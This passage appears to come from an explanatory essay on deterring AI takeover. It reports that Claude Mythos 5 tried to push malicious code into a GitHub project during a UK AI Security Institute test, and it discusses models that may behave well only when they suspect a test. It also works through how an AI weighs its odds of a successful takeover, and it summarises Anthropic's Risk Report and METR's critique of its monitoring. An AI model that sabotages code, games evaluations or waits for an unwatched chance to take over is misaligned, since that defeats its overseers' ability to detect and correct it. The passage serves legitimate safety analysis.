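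Even the whole industry might not be able to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and no court would collect after a takeover. These charges also fall on companies, so they would influence a misaligned AI only if it cared about its developer's money. They would help against a treacherous turn mainly by making companies search harder for signs of one.

### What tests can detect now

Claude Mythos 5 was not subtle when it tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Anthropic notes that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the cyberattack safeguards in Anthropic's generally released models were off.

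According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but the two organizations disagree about whether this was because training improved the models or because the models realized they were being tested.

If the newer models did suspect a test, their good results are less reassuring. But a suspicious model can't necessarily tell tests from real work, because it may be just as suspicious during real work. If it were suspicious in nearly every test but in only 5 percent of real tasks, it could behave well in tests and differently in most real tasks.

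An AI that can't tell real opportunities to take over from tests may be easier to deter. Suppose it would succeed in half of the real opportunities but thinks that nine out of ten apparent ones are tests. It would then put its chance of success at 5 percent. For the strongly risk-averse AI that is 51 percent sure of getting paid, this reduces the necessary payment from $394 to about $10.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. One limitation it lists for this argument is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

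METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

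The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their main reason for considering the risk low will become less convincing as models grow more capable, and it would apply equally to a model that behaved well only because it was still too weak to win.
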